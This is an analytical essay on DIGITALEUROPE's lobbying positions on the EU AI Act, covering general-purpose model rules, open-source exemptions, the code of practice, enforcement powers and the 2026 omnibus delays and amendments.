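The final guidelines therefore give DIGITALEUROPE most of what it wanted in practice. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. The two tests could still give different results for a company that used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to turn the model into a narrow chemistry specialist. The guidelines would probably make the company a provider, but DIGITALEUROPE's rule might exempt it because the modified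 model was no longer general-purpose. The association also wanted the rule in the Act itself because the Commission can rewrite guidelines. Its February 2026 paper on the omnibus does not repeat the request, perhaps because the guidelines had addressed most of its concern.

Neither test handles small but dangerous changes well. Technology's Legal Edge describes cases in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. Someone who removes a model's safeguards this way could use far less than a third of the compute used to train it. Also requiring the result to be a *new* general-purpose model would widen this gap.

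The guidelines are less helpful to manufacturers that develop their own models. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that a company that trains a GPAI model and sells it only as part of an AI system still counts as having put the model on the market.

### Open-source models

In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to exempt foundation models with open-source "or similarly permissive" licences from all but minimal rules. It argued that few companies can afford to train such models, so free access helps researchers and small firms, and that it also lets more people look for flaws and biases.

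The Act has a narrower exemption. Providers of open-source GPAI models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, but they must still meet the copyright duties, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. This last limit is sensible because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

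In 2025, DIGITALEUROPE also asked for the exemption to cover licences that forbid harmful uses, arguing that a developer should not lose it for trying to prevent abuse. This is reasonable, but authorities would have to distinguish safety clauses from commercial ones. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, banned certain harmful uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. A rule for responsible-use clauses would cover the first restriction but might not cover the second.

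The association also wanted open-source components to keep their exemption inside proprietary systems, even after retraining. A company that builds on an open model may be unable to supply documents the original developer never wrote, but it can document its own retraining. A broad exemption might let it sell a closed product without doing so.

### The code of practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models, and the safety and security chapter only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. One commitment in that chapter requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance,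 according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

The code somewhat resembles the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023. Unlike those codes, it is backed by legal duties. A company that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it meets those duties.

DIGITALEUROPE does not appear to have published any submission or statement of its own on the code's drafts, its final text or its enforcement since August 2026. Its June 2025 paper discusses the Commission's guidelines but not the code, which came out five weeks later. In February 2026 it mentioned the code only in a footnote, as support for companies in the absence of harmonised standards.

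Some of DIGITALEUROPE's members were more outspoken. *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), an April letter on the third draft, called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and asked for less reporting and more certainty for companies that fine-tune models. Ten of its 15 signatories were on DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 membership list, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum. One member, Italy's Anitec-Assinform, also signed EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), a May statement by ten associations that objected to mandatory outside involvement in risk assessments and to some copyright measures. DIGITALEUROPE signed neither text, so these are not its positions.

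DIGITALEUROPE's silence may reflect a division among its members. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but not Meta. The association may also have left the subject to others or commented privately.

Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of Parliament who had worked on the Act also objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators, said that the final text protected important provisions on rights and copyright, but that model providers had also won "important concessions".

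### Who should enforce the rules

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could be fined up to €6 billion.

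DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 paper tried to limit one of these powers before it took effect by asking lawmakers to delete the provisions that let authorities demand source code. It warned of leaks and a conflict with the EU–Japan trade agreement. The paper's definition of source code excludes training data and model weights (the trained parameters), so the Commission could still learn a lot without the code. But the code may be the best evidence when a company's documents don't match how its model behaves.

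DIGITALEUROPE's larger request was to take the AI Office out of the Commission and make it an independent body with wider powers across the EU. The AI Office helps write rules and guidance, interprets them and investigates companies under them. DIGITALEUROPE argued in 2025 and again in February 2026 that combining these roles within the Commission creates a conflict of interest and exposes enforcement to political pressure.

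The second point is stronger. The Commission also negotiates trade deals, so it might treat an American company leniently to protect a deal or punish it to gain leverage. An independent office would make both less likely, and it might well be tougher on DIGITALEUROPE's own members.

However, the Commission already both makes and enforces policy in competition law, where companies can challenge its decisions in court. A new agency would take time to set up, and EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give it. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which DIGITALEUROPE cites as an example of an independent body, is a poor precedent because it belongs to a government department and cannot impose fines. The AI Office remains part of the Commission.

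DIGITALEUROPE also proposed an Industry Advisory Council that the independent office would have to consult. DIGITALEUROPE expected the Act's existing Advisory Forum, which includes academics and civil society, to give industry only a few seats. A regulator with a special duty to consult the companies it can fine would be less independent than the one DIGITALEUROPE says it wants, although officials do need to learn from companies about their models.

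## Delay and simplification: from the 48-month request to the 2026 omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I products from August 2027. DIGITALEUROPE wanted more time even before lawmakers settled these dates. Its view of how a delay should work has changed, but its main reason is still that companies should not have to comply before they have harmonised standards to follow.

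### From 48 months to fixed dates

In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE asked for a transition period of at least 48 months. It cited the EU's medical device rules, for which the Commission had proposed an extension of at least three and a half years because of problems with product assessments. A 48-month period starting in August 2024 would have ended in August 2028. Lawmakers allowed 24 months for Annex III systems and 36 months for Annex I products.

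In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE proposed instead that each requirement apply automatically 12 months after the publication of its standard. The standards were officially due in August 2025, but the CEN-CENELEC committee drafting them expected the first in mid-2026 and thought the full set might not be ready before December 2026.

A year is a reasonable time to turn a standard into working procedures, but the rule had no final date. If the committee never agreed on a data quality standard, the duty to control data quality might never apply. Companies help write these standards, so the firms subject to the duty could also delay it.

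The Commission combined the two approaches in November 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), known as the AI omnibus, set default start dates of December 2027 for the Annex III rules and August 2028 for the Annex I rules. The Commission could start the rules sooner, within six months, if it decided that companies had adequate support. On the day of the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) called the delays necessary.

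By February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE wanted the two default dates without the option of an earlier start, because companies could not plan around a date that depended on a Commission decision. The association gave up some protection against late standards in exchange for this certainty. It still said that industry needed at least 12 months with a finished standard, but it now expected some standards only in 2027. A standard published in June 2027 would leave a company six months before the Annex III rules applied.

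### Why DIGITALEUROPE wanted a separate delay

The Commission had put the delay and its other amendments into one proposal. To be useful, the delay had to become law before 2 August 2026, less than nine months after the Commission proposed it. DIGITALEUROPE noted that EU laws had taken about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term, and that the AI Act had taken 39. It worried that lawmakers would refuse to discuss larger changes for fear of missing the deadline. It therefore asked for a short, separate law containing only the delay, which would leave time to debate the rest. In the accompanying press release, *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), it called the choice between a timely delay and proper reform a "false dilemma".

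On 12 March 2026 the association repeated the request in the joint industry statement, which lists 48 signatories, including DIGITALEUROPE. Of the other 47, 27 were on its 2023 membership list. The remaining 20 include the car makers' association ACEA, the German industry federation BDI and Eurochambres, which represents chambers of commerce. The statement therefore shows support well beyond the association's members.

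The signatories cited the EU's sustainability omnibus as a precedent. In February 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some company reporting and due diligence duties, separately from its proposed changes to what those duties require. The Council agreed its position on 26 March, and Parliament chose its urgent procedure on 1 April and approved the delay on 3 April.

The sustainability delay shows that the EU can pass a delay in weeks, but the Commission had drafted it as a separate proposal from the start. In March 2026, the Commission would have had to write a new AI proposal while Parliament and the Council were already working on the existing one. The Council's negotiating position dates from 13 March, the day after the letter (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

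Lawmakers kept the package together. Parliament wanted to move every product in Section A of Annex I to Section B, but the Council's position did not include this. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed over Annex I. The *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), issued by a group of technology associations on 10 April, had called for a quick agreement.

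Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. DIGITALEUROPE was right that the timetable was tight, but wrong to expect it to leave no room for larger changes, since the final law moved machinery to Section B. The deadline may have helped supporters of that move, because their opponents needed a deal too.

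### Missing standards and the fallback for them

DIGITALEUROPE's case for delay is hard to reconcile with its opposition to common specifications, the rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. In 2023 it wanted the Commission's power to adopt them "strictly limited, if not excluded", and in 2025 it asked lawmakers to delete the power. But following common specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following standards, so a company that cannot comply because it has no standard should presumably welcome them.

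DIGITALEUROPE argues that officials drafting common specifications would write worse rules than engineers, with less regard for international practice. It adds that the mere possibility of such specifications discourages companies from investing in standards, since a firm might send an expert to committee meetings for three years only for the Commission to publish its own text.

DIGITALEUROPE addressed the tension in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It wrote that companies without a standard can still prove compliance by other means, and that the EU should fix the standards process instead of creating a substitute. It admitted that using those other means can be more burdensome than following common specifications.

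That admission weakens the reply. Suppose a small company makes software for screening loan applicants, and the data standard is a year late. Common specifications would give the company a published text to follow, and without them it would be in the situation DIGITALEUROPE says companies cannot handle. The investment argument is also weaker than it looks, because the Act requires the Commission to repeal common specifications once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements.

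DIGITALEUROPE's two requests of June 2025, to abolish common specifications and to delay each duty until a year after the relevant standard, would have been particularly hard to justify together. If both had been granted, a deadlock in the committee would have done the industry very little harm. The association's worry about quality is fair, but it is a better reason to consult engineers on common specifications, as DIGITALEUROPE suggested in 2023, than to abolish them.

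### The case against waiting

The Commission at first refused to delay the Act. In July 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the Act set legal deadlines. A few days later, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. EDRi campaigns for digital rights and BEUC represents consumers.

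The critics later objected to the amendments as well. In April 2026, groups representing civil society, consumers, doctors and hospitals defended the Act's scope in their *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Amnesty International and eight other organisations then asked lawmakers to reject the May deal, arguing that it weakened the Act and normalised using simplification laws to reopen protections for fundamental rights.

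The delay lets employers rank job applicants for 16 more months with software that the Act's high-risk rules do not yet require anyone to test. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still apply, but applicants can rarely see why the software ranked them low. The delay also penalises companies that prepared for the original date, since their competitors can postpone the same costs.

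The legacy clause makes the delay more significant. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start date therefore exempts more systems. A company that launches ranking software in November 2027 could sell the same version to private employers in 2031 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Most software changes often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption. But the clause gives the company a reason to put off a redesign that would make the software fairer.

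DIGITALEUROPE supports the clause because product makers need continuity. A manufacturer may spend years developing and certifying a machine, and it would be odd to require a new assessment for the 500th unit when the identical 499th needed none. This argument is good for machines with long production cycles but less persuasive for software that a company can update overnight.

Despite the critics' case, the standards were still missing. Several member states had not yet set up their enforcement authorities either, and rules that few companies understood and nobody enforced would have protected people poorly. A delay with a fixed end date is easier to defend than one that lasts until the standards are ready.

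### What the omnibus changed

The table compares the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, with DIGITALEUROPE's February 2026 requests and the Commission's proposal.

| Subject | DIGITALEUROPE's request | Commission proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application dates | December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, in a separate law | The same dates, with an earlier start possible | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with no earlier start |
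| Annex I products | Treat all of them under Section B | No move in the omnibus, but a separate proposal to move medical devices | Machinery moves to Section B |
| Legacy clause | Cover later units of the same type and model, and put this in a binding article | Cover them, but explain this only in a recital | The same as the proposal |
| Registration | Abolish it | Abolish it for exempt Annex III systems | Keep it, with less information on exempt systems |
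| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Replace them with data protection assessments, or at least combine the two | Keep them | Keep them, but let deployers reuse data protection assessments |
| Source-code access | Delete it | Keep it | Keep it, including for the AI Office |
| CE marking | Delete it for AI systems | Keep it | Keep it |
| Sensitive data for bias correction | One set of rules, based on the GDPR | A separate article in the AI Act with fixed safeguards | A separate article that covers more companies than the 2024 Act, with fixed safeguards |

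A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but it does not create rules by itself. DIGITALEUROPE therefore got its preferred reading of the legacy clause, but not the legal certainty it wanted. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The machinery change requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, covering matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, and the level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. This addresses much of the earlier objection that Section B sets no minimum and no deadline, but the law provides no automatic substitute if the Commission is late.

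Other products remain in Section A, with some requirements eased. By August 2027 the Commission must identify AI Act duties that it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Software used only for convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Notified bodies approved under product laws can check AI systems before receiving a separate AI designation, if they meet certain conditions and apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. In 2023 DIGITALEUROPE had asked for automatic recognition of these bodies.

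Lawmakers rejected even the Commission's more limited proposal on registration. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must still register it, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still find the system and ask for the full assessment, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the exemption is justified.

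The change to impact assessments is close to what DIGITALEUROPE called its minimum in 2023. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights, and many must also assess the risks of processing personal data. Letting them use the same material for both assessments is sensible. Replacing one assessment with the other would have gone too far, because a benefits office could handle its data properly and still use a system that wrongly rejects disabled applicants.

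DIGITALEUROPE hardened its position on source code. In 2021 and 2023 it asked that authorities see the code only as a last resort. The 2024 Act largely met this request for high-risk systems, allowing access only when it is necessary and when tests and documents have proved insufficient. In 2025 DIGITALEUROPE nevertheless asked lawmakers to delete the power to access source code. The omnibus instead gives the same power to the AI Office for the AI systems it supervises.

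DIGITALEUROPE has a stronger case on bias. Companies may need data on ethnicity or health to check whether a system discriminates, and the law allows this only when "strictly necessary". They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. DIGITALEUROPE objected that bias can return while a system is in use. A lender that corrects a bias and deletes the data might have to collect it again after updating the system. Keeping the data indefinitely would also be risky, but lawmakers could have let companies keep it for a limited monitoring period.

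The association also asked to delete Article 82, under which authorities can act against an AI system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. It feared countries would impose different extra duties. Lawmakers rightly kept the article, because standards cannot anticipate every danger and an authority that finds one should not have to wait for a new standard. Lawmakers also kept common specifications.

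Companies also got less extra time than they wanted for transparency. The Commission proposed giving providers of generative AI systems already on the market six more months to meet the requirement to mark output as artificial. DIGITALEUROPE wanted 12 months, and wanted the delay to cover deployers and other transparency duties as well. The law gave providers four months, until 2 December 2026. On the same day, new bans took effect on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

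### DIGITALEUROPE's reaction and its next requests

DIGITALEUROPE issued its main public response after the political deal in May, before the formal votes. It called the machinery change "a major win", noted that the change matched a proposal in its joint letter, and credited lawmakers with listening to industry. It also complained that lawmakers had left out medical devices.

The match alone does not show that the letter caused the change. Parliament and the Council had started from different positions, and moving one product group was an obvious compromise. The Commission had already proposed similar treatment for medical devices. The law's stated reasons for the new dates are late standards and missing national authorities, which were problems regardless of DIGITALEUROPE's complaints. Its lobbying may have helped, but showing this would take evidence that it persuaded lawmakers.

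The association also said the deal would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. In March it had used the same doubtful total for all initial compliance costs, so the figure cannot also be the cost of duplication alone. Machinery makers will still have to meet AI requirements, through machinery law.

DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about medical devices may prove premature, because a separate Commission proposal to revise medical device law would move these products to Section B. In a statement published by the Council of the EU, the Commission said the deal does not affect that proposal.

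DIGITALEUROPE's other requests concern the digital omnibus. In its November 2025 and February 2026 statements, DIGITALEUROPE argued that politicians were paying too much attention to privacy rules and too little to two laws that cost industry more:

- The Data Act requires companies to share certain data. DIGITALEUROPE wants sharing between businesses to be voluntary, and wants the rules on switching cloud providers to respect existing contracts and exclude customised ones.
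- The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products. The association wants simpler rules for low-risk products, such as toothbrushes and industrial sensors, and more realistic deadlines for standards.

DIGITALEUROPE also supports a single platform for reporting cybersecurity incidents, provided that the different laws require the same information at the same time. A hospital supplier hit by one attack would then file one report instead of several. It wants the platform to cover AI incidents too. This seems one of its easier requests to grant, since authorities would still receive the information.

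The Commission is also preparing a "fitness check", a review of how EU digital laws work together. DIGITALEUROPE warned in February that lawmakers might use this review as an excuse to postpone serious reform of the AI Act. But it also presented removing CE marking from AI systems as preparation for changes that might follow the review. The association argues that the mark suits physical goods and gives software users little information. It may be right, but removing the mark would save little, because providers of digital systems can already display it digitally.
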